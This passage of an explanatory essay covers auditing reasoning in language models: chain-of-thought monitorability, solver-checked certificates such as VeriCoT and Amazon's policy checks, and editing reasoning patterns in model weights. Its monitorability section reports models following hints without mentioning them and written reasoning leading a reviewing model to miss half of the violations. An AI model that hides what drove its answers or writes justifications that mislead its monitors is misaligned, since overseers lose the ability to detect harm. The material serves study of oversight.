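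*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares the two kinds of hint in eleven models. For each model, it takes the rate at which the model followed a hint without mentioning it and subtracts the rate at which the model gave the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was positive for all eleven models, although the largest was about ten times the smallest. With hints that required computation, the models showed little unmentioned hint-following beyond the no-hint rate. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with a difference of 17 percentage points.

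The study also corrects for a flaw in an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, which included questions the models couldn't answer without help. Removing those questions cut the rate at which models followed complex hints by about half.

This suggests that a chain of thought is most informative when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without one. If a model stops partway through a long deduction, its text may show where. But the difficulty at which a model needs a chain of thought rises as models improve, because better models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

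### Will future models reveal less?

Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that an observer can tell what it is doing, for example whether it is about to cause harm. Monitorability requires less than faithfulness, since written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan and still omit the rule that produced it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two measurable proxies for monitorability.

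The first proxy is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. OpenAI found that this improves with lower perplexity in the base model and with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a text with $N$ pieces. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better pretraining lowers perplexity, so it also tends to produce models that can do more reasoning out of sight.

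The other proxy is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the wording or form of its chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier study of controllability by OpenAI and several universities. One task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

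In that study, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. The November study reports that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The earlier study's reassuring result therefore doesn't hold in general, and the effect probably depends on what the training rewards and which model is trained.

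OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still rely on the text when it does write. Controllability measures only what a model can do when instructed, and the Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some trials models with more control were no better at avoiding detection. A model also evidently doesn't need much control over its reasoning text to omit something important from it. R1 had the lowest controllability in the earlier study, yet it left out the hint in 61% of cases in Anthropic's experiment.

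Even so, OpenAI concludes from the two proxies together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

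### Combining the text with other evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, called written reasoning a promising but fragile source of evidence and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. Later results support that advice. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors detect more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing.

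A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation, and the result covers only one pair of closely related models. A plausible justification may have made some violations look acceptable. A cautious reviewer could judge the actions first and read the reasoning afterwards.

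In an audit of inference rules, a model's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a model writes "the lights are on, so the shop must be open", the examiner has a specific inference to test, which might have taken much longer to find with black-box questions. The examiner can repeat the question to see how often the step appears, then delete or change the step to see whether the answer depends on it. Black-box tests with nonsense words and the other conditional forms can show how far the pattern extends. With white-box access, patching and ablation can help locate the part of the network that makes the step.

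An examiner learns more from finding a suspicious step in the text than from finding none. The model might have written the step without relying on it, but the examiner can check that. If the text has no suspicious steps, the examiner has nothing in particular to check, and the answer may still have come from a hint or shortcut that the text doesn't mention.

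## Can each answer be checked instead of the rules behind it?

If a model had to supply a certificate with every answer, an examiner could reject wrong answers without finding out which rules the model applies. A certificate is evidence that accompanies a single answer and that a fairly simple program can check, such as the proofs that LCF and Lean accept. *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares certificates to tax returns, which an inspector can check without knowing how the taxpayer thinks. The return sets out the calculation behind the amount owed, and the inspector only has to compare each line with the relevant part of the tax code.

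The essay argues that it is often much easier to show that one answer is correct than to show that a system never gives a wrong one. But if the certificate for an answer fails the check, the user is left without an answer. Software flying an aircraft through bad weather can't wait for a better proof the way a mathematician can.

### From English to a solver

Most answers are in ordinary language, so somebody first has to translate them into a logical language that a machine can check, a step called formalisation. An SMT solver can then look for values that make a list of logical and arithmetical conditions true together. To test an argument, we give the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. Any values that satisfy them all are a counterexample, and if none exist, the argument is valid.

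Here is the argument that a shop must be open because its lights are on:

```
(declare-const shop-open Bool)
(declare-const lights-on Bool)
(assert (=> shop-open lights-on))
(assert lights-on)
(assert (not shop-open))
(check-sat)
```

The first two lines introduce statements that can be true or false. The next two give the premises, with `=>` for "if … then", and the fifth negates the conclusion. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, because all three conditions hold when the lights are on and the shop is closed, so the argument is invalid. For modus tollens, the last two conditions become `(not lights-on)` and `shop-open`. The solver then returns "unsat", so the argument is valid.

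Anyone can check a counterexample by putting the values back into the premises. An "unsat" result requires more trust, because solvers are large programs and the user has to believe that the search missed nothing. Some solvers can write out a proof that a smaller program can check.

### Checking a chain of thought

In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) use a solver to check each step of a model's written reasoning. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model's reasoning has four steps.

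1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question states this, so VeriCoT adds it as a premise.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow yet, because nothing connects ages with birth years. A language model suggests the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the solver confirms that the step now follows.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's more generous limit of 21.
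4. Charlie qualifies. This follows from the earlier steps.

Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had put Charlie's age at no more than 15, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. This is wrong for the premise as they formalise it, which implies only that Charlie is at most 18. Someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the solver would find the step unsupported but not contradictory. To produce a contradiction, the premise would also need a lower limit, such as 17, the youngest that someone born in 2005 could have been in 2023. The step would probably fail either way, but the example shows how easy it is to leave part of the intended meaning out of a formula.

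VeriCoT can also turn a bad rule into a premise. If a model concludes that a shop is open because its lights are on, the step would follow once the premise "if the lights are on, the shop is open" is added. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise used premises like this to avoid ever reaching a conclusion, but here a person can read the premise and reject it. If nobody does, the faulty step passes. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge the premises, and the model rated between 84% and 93% of the commonsense ones acceptable, depending on the subject.

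They tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also did the translating.

| Questions | All answers that were right | Reasoning that passed the check | Right answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

The check is clearly useful for logic puzzles. In biomedicine, it rejected about three-quarters of the reasoning, and nearly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formalised steps follow from the formalised premises. It can't guarantee that the translation or the premises are right.

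### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a similar service for companies whose chatbots answer questions about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) describes how it works. Language models formalise the company's policy once, in advance, and people can correct the result. The service then formalises each chatbot answer, and a solver compares it with the policy.

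Their example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and are sold in packs of five at 60 cents per credit. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough.

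| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The solver found the second column, a counterexample to the chatbot's answer, and anyone can confirm it with a calculator. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

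Another complication, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a senior who uses credits pays more with the discount than without it, because the processing fee is larger than the saving. The policy doesn't specify whether seniors can decline the discount. If they can, 15 credits and $22.50 in cash come to $34.65 after tax, so a senior with $35 could get in. If they can't, $35 isn't enough. Whoever formalises the policy has to choose one of these readings, and the solver's output won't show that the policy was ambiguous.

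An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. It approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. They report "soundness" of 99.4%, by which they mean the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals:

$$1 - \frac{10}{1689} \approx 99.4\%$$

A service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, which differs from what logicians mean by soundness. Someone who receives an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals were correct. That share was 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

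The service also approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. An and colleagues consider this acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than passing a question to staff. However, staff or further automatic revision would have to deal with most of the valid answers. Three language models acting as judges approved about twice as many valid answers when all three had to agree, but they also made 30 wrong approvals.

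Nobody had corrected the formalised policies in this test. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrongful approvals from two to none. This is encouraging, but it is based on only 20 approvals, so the true share of approvals that are wrong could still be almost 14%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the policy.

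The Ryanair study also shows what such corrections involve. The policy first rules out refunds for anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation didn't encode the second rule as an exception to the first, so the two contradicted each other for any passenger denied boarding. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a simple check would have approved both "you are entitled to a refund" and "you are not". The service checks for contradictions first and reported this case as impossible, which led the reviewers to the faulty rules.

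### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Certificates suit mathematics better than refund policies because mathematical claims are already fairly precise. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from one of its models, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

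About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (end of November 2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and about 216 don't.

Barring kernel bugs like those found over the summer, a complete Lean proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to check that the proof adds no axioms and contains no `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a gap temporarily. Lean can list both. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

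OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalised results may contain faults. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. A proof checker would normally catch a sign error, because the steps that depend on it would fail.

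Mathematicians have since found more problems. According to an article in *The Conversation* cited by Infobae, OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose faults invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. The three withdrawals don't provide an error rate, because they came before outside mathematicians had time to read most of the collection.

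A certificate can also support a result without supporting the explanation published with it. In September, OpenAI released a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the theorem is proved, but the written argument still needs checking. Similarly, Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the computation it used.

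Outside examiners also need to see the proof. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of another famous problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can check the claim.

### When the formula means something else

The main weakness of this approach is that a solver or proof checker checks only the translation. If somebody formalises "if the shop is open, its lights are on" as "if the lights are on, the shop is open", the solver will accept the inference that the shop is open because its lights are on. A model that confuses the two sentences when it reasons may well confuse them when it translates, and the solver would then approve the fallacy it was supposed to catch.

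A mistranslation can also go unnoticed when it doesn't change the answer being checked. If the rule in Charlie's case said "under 20" instead of "under 21", Charlie would still qualify, but a 20-year-old would wrongly lose the benefit. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to detect such errors by judging whether a translation is equivalent to a reference version.

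Back-translation can check a formalisation without a reference version. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett formalise a statement, translate the formula back into English, formalise that English, and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. If the formulas disagree, something went wrong, and the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both formulas can contain the same mistake. If the first formula reverses the sentence about the shop, an accurate back-translation will reverse it too, and the second formula will match the first. A person could catch this mistake by comparing the back-translation with the original sentence.

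Amazon's service compares several translations instead. Three language models translate each answer separately, and by default the service approves it only if all three translations agree. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 of the 558 answers that weren't valid, or 4.8%. If three translations went wrong independently at that rate, all three would be wrong only about once in 9,000 cases:

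$$0.048^3 \approx 0.00011$$

In the test, requiring agreement still left 10 wrongful approvals, or about one in 56. One likely reason is that all three translations rely on the same formalised policy, so they share any mistake in it. Language models may also misread the same sentence in the same way. Requiring agreement also reduced the share of valid answers approved from 28% to 14.9%.

Concrete cases can also test a translation. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* has a model generate specific examples, which a solver checks against the general formula. For the benefits rule, a 20-year-old and a 21-year-old who each live with a parent would be good examples, because the rule should treat them differently. These cases would expose the "under 20" mistake, provided the model gives the right answer for each.

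People can also review the formal statements and leave the proofs to the machine. This works well in mathematics, where a proof of millions of lines may support a one-page statement. The reviewer also has to read the definitions behind the statement, because a theorem about "solutions" means little if the definition of a solution is wrong. A company policy requires much more review. Amazon's service turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. It can display the rules in English, using fixed templates so that no language model can introduce new errors, but An and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of interacting rules are hard to review by hand. XCON's maintainers had the same difficulty.

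### What a checked answer leaves unknown

An accepted certificate shows that the answer can be validly derived, but not that the model has a sound rule. A model that affirms the consequent will sometimes reach a true conclusion, and another program may then find a valid proof of it.

Collections of successful proofs are especially poor evidence of how the model reasons in general, because they leave out its failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands. For an audit, rejected reasoning may be more useful than accepted proofs. If many of the steps VeriCoT rejects affirm the consequent, for example, an examiner has found a rule to test and perhaps revise.

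Many questions also have no agreed formalisation, such as whether a driver took reasonable care or whether a treatment is worth its side effects. Even the word "or" can be hard to formalise. A checker that used the standard logic of obligation would approve the inference from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post the letter or burn it".

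## Can an outsider change one rule without disturbing the others?

Suppose an examiner finds that a model affirms the consequent, whether the question is about lit shops or nonsense words. The examiner could write the correct rule into the prompt, the text the model receives with the question. They could retrain the model on examples with the right answers, which adjusts its weights gradually. Or they could identify the weights that matter most for this pattern and change only those.

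Anyone who can send the model text can use a prompt, but a prompt works only while it stays in the model's context. Retraining and weight editing require control of the weights. They also change the model for every later question, so a careless change can spoil answers that nobody was trying to correct.

### Is it enough to tell a reasoner the rule?

Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepted every rule that Achilles offered and still drew no conclusion. Kripke turned this into an argument about changing one's logic, which philosophers call the adoption problem. Boghossian and Wright (2024) date the argument to 1974 in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*. Kripke was arguing against the idea that people could adopt a new logic the way they adopt a scientific theory, as Hilary Putnam had proposed for quantum mechanics.

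Romina Padró makes the argument in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* using a character called Harry, who has never inferred an instance from a general statement. Harry believes that all the animals in a certain movie talk and that Alex is an animal in the movie, but he doesn't conclude that Alex talks. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. To use this principle, he would have to reason that "all the animals in the movie talk" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies each of its instances. That is itself a step from a general statement to an instance, so Harry can use the principle only if he can already make the kind of inference we meant to teach him.

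In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) reply that accepting a principle and having a skill are different kinds of knowledge, and that people get from the first to the second by training. For example, nobody can do the Fosbury Flop, the backwards high jump, just by memorising the instructions.

Harry can't train himself, however. He could tell himself to infer an instance from any general statement he believes, but he wouldn't know when to do it, and would draw pointless conclusions about random objects. A better instruction would be "if I want to know about something, and it is an F, and all Fs are G, then infer that it is G". To follow that, he would have to apply a general conditional to a particular case, which is what he can't do.

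A coach avoids this problem by deciding when the instruction applies. The coach picks a case, gives Harry the two premises and tells him to infer that Alex talks. After many such cases, Harry starts to draw such conclusions without help. Devitt and Roberts also consider brain surgery, which they find less interesting because Harry wouldn't learn anything.

The three routes closely resemble prompting, retraining and weight editing. Padró doesn't count training as adoption, because she requires Harry's acceptance of the principle to be his only reason for the new practice. An examiner doesn't need to settle that dispute, since they need the model to take the right steps, however it came to do so. But the coach, like any black-box examiner, can't be certain whether Harry has learned modus ponens or quodus ponens.

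A modern language model isn't much like Harry, either. Kean and Boix-Adsera's two models already judged modus ponens almost perfectly. To follow a prompt that warns against affirming the consequent, such a model must recognise an argument's form and apply a general instruction, and it may be able to do both. Devitt and Roberts distinguish acquiring a basic rule from dropping a bad one, and they mention affirming the consequent as a habit that a logic course might cure. The adoption problem therefore limits prompting mainly for rules that a model needs in order to follow any prompt.

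### How a model follows a rule in its prompt

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked inside three models that were following a conditional instruction. The instruction was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. The prompt also included eight worked examples and ended with a new number. The researchers wanted to know whether a model tests the number in one place and then chooses the matching word in another.

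The researchers used activation patching at the last word of a prompt whose number was above 5, so the right answer was "dog". In some of the prompts that supplied the activations, they swapped the rule so that high numbers meant "cat" and low numbers meant "dog". Under the swapped rule, the same result on the test of whether the number is above 5 leads to the other answer word.

| Prompt that supplied the activations | Number above 5? | Its own answer | New answer if the layer carries the test result | New answer if the layer carries the answer word |
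|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, low number | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | No | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the test result almost every time. From layer 23 on, they followed the answer word. Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, they found a layer that carried the test result separately, by a standard they had set in advance. The exception, Qwen in Tamil, narrowly missed the standard at the layer their procedure selected but met it at a nearby one.

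The researchers found no equally general mechanism for choosing the word. A small set of directions in the activations switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly on new numbers, but the same directions worked at most 1.3% of the time when the answers were "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, the directions still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rest of the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese. Testing only that pair of words would have made the switch look more general than it is.

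The result fits Kripke's picture fairly well. A user can put almost any conditional into the prompt because the model's weights already give it a way of testing conditions and acting on them. The study doesn't show what would happen in a model without that ability. It also doesn't show that the written rule was enough by itself, since the eight examples also illustrated it. An examiner with white-box access can use the middle layers to tell, before the model answers, whether it judged a condition to be true.

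### From editing facts to editing rules

Before 2025, most research on changing selected weights dealt with single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A method from 2022 called ROME finds a layer that matters for the fact and treats its weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. An input pattern $k$, the key, goes in and an output $v$ comes out. The simplest edit that makes the key $k$ return a new value $v^*$ is

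$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. But any other input $x$ also changes, in proportion to how much it resembles $k$:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

An input that has nothing in common with $k$ keeps its old output, and an input for which the fraction is a half gets half the change. ROME's full formula also adjusts for which inputs are common, to limit the spillover. MEMIT, from the same research group, edits many facts at once, and the later AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge.

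An inference rule is harder to change because it applies to any subject. A correction to the faulty step about shops must also apply to medicines, contracts and made-up words. It must also leave modus ponens unchanged, even though the faulty form shares a premise and most of its wording with modus ponens.

### Success, generality and locality

In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to edit one reasoning pattern without disturbing the others. In their example, a model starts from the premise that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, then infers from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm. This inference is invalid because the scan could show swelling alone.

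They define a reasoning pattern as a set of premises and a question with placeholders for the content. Anyone can fill in the placeholders to produce a new version of the same pattern. An edit should meet three requirements:

- **Success:** the model gives the desired answer on the examples used for the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the right answer on other versions of the same pattern.
- **Locality:** questions that it answered correctly before the edit stay correct.

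The test questions come from a collection called ContextHub. In one pattern, if A or B is true then C is true, but C is false, and the question is whether B is true. In one version of it, uplift or erosion produces steep mountains, an area has none, and the question is whether erosion shaped it. The possible answers are true, false and impossible to tell. Each pattern has five variations in each of 12 subject areas, which makes 60 versions. Difficulty level 1 has 360 questions, so it must contain only six patterns. By the same arithmetic, level 2 has ten and level 3 has 48.

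Lei and colleagues first tried ordinary retraining on a single example and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A higher rate improved generality but reduced locality. To find out why, they measured how much the circuits for different patterns overlap.

1. Take ten versions of a pattern. For each one, write a second prompt with the same premises that asks only about the first statement in them, so that the model has less inferring to do.
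2. For every connection between components of the network, estimate how much the score of the right answer would change if that connection carried its signal from the second prompt. Testing each connection separately would take far too long, so the estimate multiplies the change in the signal by the answer's sensitivity to it:
$$\text{effect}(e) \approx \nabla_{v_e} s \cdot \left(v_e^{\text{second}} - v_e^{\text{original}}\right)$$
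Here $v_e$ is the signal on connection $e$, and $s$ is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer.
3. Average the effects over the ten versions, give each connection a weight $w(e)$ according to how much the answer suffers, and keep the top 5% as the pattern's circuit.
4. Calculate the distance between the circuits of two patterns $i$ and $j$:
$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}$$

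Suppose three connections have weights 4, 2 and 0 in one circuit and 2, 2 and 4 in the other. The smaller weights for each connection add up to 4 and the larger ones to 10, so the distance is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

The researchers then edited one pattern at a time and measured how much accuracy changed on each of the others. The closer two patterns' circuits were, the more editing one pattern tended to affect the other. The correlation held across different random seeds, subsets of the data and amounts of editing. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and say that interference is proportional to overlap.

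"Law" is a strong word for a correlation in these experiments. The evidence is also a little weaker than it looks, because two of the paper's three distance measures are the same as printed. The "edit distance" adds up the differences between the weights and divides by the same total of larger weights as the other measure. The results are identical because the difference between two numbers is always the larger minus the smaller. The third measure, which also considers where in the network the connections are, is a separate check. Interference counts changes in either direction, so a pattern that improved after an edit to its neighbour counts as disturbed.

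### Separating the circuits before the edit

If overlap causes the interference, pulling the circuits apart beforehand should help. Lei and colleagues built a method called REdit to do this. It retrains the model so that different versions of one pattern use similar connections and different patterns use different ones. For each pattern, the training procedure minimises

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\text{same}}}{e^{\text{same}} + \sum_j e^{\text{other}_j}}$$

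where "same" is the similarity between two circuits measured from different versions of that pattern, and each "other" is its similarity to another pattern's circuit. With one other pattern and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the value is 0.51. If training moves the similarities to 0.95 and 0.1, the value falls to 0.36.

Two safeguards protect what the model already does well. One penalises changes to its predictions on questions it gets right. The other halves the part of each update that would most directly affect its answers on the pattern being trained. The procedure also works on small batches of patterns and averages the results, so that the separation carries over to patterns not used in training. It takes 200 steps of about a minute each on four A100 processors.

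The edit itself happens only after that. It uses LoRA, a common retraining method that leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and trains a small correction to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction built from two matrices of width 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The researchers trained the correction on one example at a time, for ten steps.

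The table compares REdit with LoRA alone, ROME and AlphaEdit on Qwen-2.5-3B. Each pair of figures gives generality and then locality, in per cent.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 / – | 53.2 / – | 45.1 / – |
| LoRA | 63.8 / 84.9 | 58.4 / 91.5 | 50.1 / 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 / 89.8 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 51.5 / 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 / 87.0 | 58.8 / 93.3 | 54.2 / 92.2 |
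| REdit | 74.1 / 94.3 | 64.8 / 94.3 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

### Reading the scores

The locality figures make sense only as the share of the model's correct answers on other patterns that stayed correct after an edit, which is how the paper defines locality in words. Its printed formula instead gives the model's accuracy on those patterns after the edit. But the unedited model was right only 60.7% of the time at level 1, and correcting one pattern could hardly raise its accuracy on the others to 94.3%. The paper also gives no locality for the unedited model, although it could have if locality were simply accuracy. Under the written definition, the 94.3% means that a REdit edit at level 1 spoiled about one in 18 of the model's correct answers on other patterns.

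REdit's advantage is clear at level 1 but small at level 3. At level 3, its generality is 0.8 points above AlphaEdit's, which is within the reported variation between runs, and its locality is slightly lower than ROME's. But ROME has a much lower success rate on the edited examples.

At level 3, REdit reduced the error rate on held-out cases of the edited pattern from 54.9% to 45.0%, removing less than a fifth of the errors. At level 1, it removed about a third. A model that had acquired the correct rule would do far better, so the edits are better described as making the right answer more likely for questions of a certain form than as replacing one rule with another.

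Some of the improvement may come from a shift towards one answer rather than from learning the pattern. Every version of a pattern has the same right answer, so a model that has become slightly more likely to answer "false" will score better on any pattern whose answer is "false". Locality would reveal this only through patterns with other answers. Separating the circuits also raised the model's accuracy at all three levels before anyone made an edit. Lei and colleagues regard this as a bonus, but it means that REdit changes more than the selected rule.

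On the other hand, one example and ten training steps are very little to learn from. Harry's coach gives him many cases, and these results don't show how well LoRA would do with several hundred varied examples.

REdit also had the best generality on a second model, Gemma-3-1B, and on questions about dates, but its side effects vary. On Gemma at level 1, generality rose from 47.1% to 70.8%, but locality was only 80.6%, so the edits spoiled almost one in five correct answers on other patterns.

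### Stating a formula and using it

A model can also learn to state a rule without learning to apply it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied this with 200 rules from mathematics and physics, extending RuleEdit, an earlier benchmark of 80 geometry rules. These rules are statements about a subject, closer to MYCIN's rules than to modus ponens, but the same problem is likely to arise with inference rules.

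The benchmark gives each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. The edits replace true rules with false ones, so a model can't succeed by using what it already knew. One edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from the square root of their product to the square root of their sum. For 16 and 9, the edited model should answer 5 instead of 12.

To find out where a model stores each form of a rule, the researchers added noise to the rule's name in the prompt. They then patched the original activations back in, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the right continuation. In GPT-J-6B, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and instances on layers 13 to 15. Formulas and descriptions also depended on earlier layers than instances in two Qwen models and a Llama.

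Wang and colleagues therefore made one change in the early layers for the formula and the description, and another in the middle layers for the instance. The table shows their results on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The "prompt" row is for a model that received the new rule as text.

| Method | Gives the new rule | Gives it when rephrased | Applies it to numbers | Consistent across all three forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
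| ROME | 93.2 | 39.8 | 33.9 | 15.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 51.7 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Prompt | 92.6 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 27.2 |
| Multi-layer editing | 96.5 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 85.5 |

Prompting did better than both older editing methods on everything except the original wording. This is encouraging for someone without access to the weights, but the model applied the rule to numbers correctly only about half the time, even with the rule in the prompt.

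The large gap in the last column is due less to the choice of layers than to how many forms each method received at once. The researchers applied the older methods to each form separately but gave their own method all three together. In a test on Qwen2-7B, they edited all three forms but made the changes in the same layers. Consistency was 82.5%, compared with 19.6% for MEMIT and 87.6% for the full method. The choice of layers mattered more for numerical problems, where the scores, in the same order, were 50.6%, 39.9% and 64.6%.

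The multi-layer edits also had substantial side effects, with locality scores on the benchmark between 34% and 52% across the four models. These scores aren't comparable with those in the REdit study, which used a different test, but they are far too low to assume that the rest of the model is unaffected.

### What to test after an edit

After editing a model to stop it affirming the consequent, an examiner should first test it on versions of the fallacy that the edit didn't use, including versions with nonsense words, other phrasings and other languages. The tests should require the model to apply the rule as well as state it. If the model normally writes out its reasoning, the tests should also include longer problems in which the fallacy would be one step among several.

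The most important unedited patterns to test are those most similar to the edited one. A model could learn to answer "nothing follows" whenever it sees a conditional. It would then score perfectly on affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, but fail every case of modus ponens and modus tollens. An average over many patterns can hide this damage. With six patterns, an average locality of 94.3% could mean that four of the five unedited patterns are unchanged and the fifth has lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. The examiner should therefore report each pattern separately. Measuring circuit overlap can help the examiner choose which patterns to test most heavily, but it can't rule out damage to the others.

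The examiner can make these comparisons only if they have kept the old model or its answers, because locality depends on what the model got right before the edit. The comparisons also need many questions, and ContextHub's 60 versions of a pattern are too few to show that an edit spoils less than 1% of the answers. The examiner needs separate tests for facts, arithmetic and ordinary conversation.

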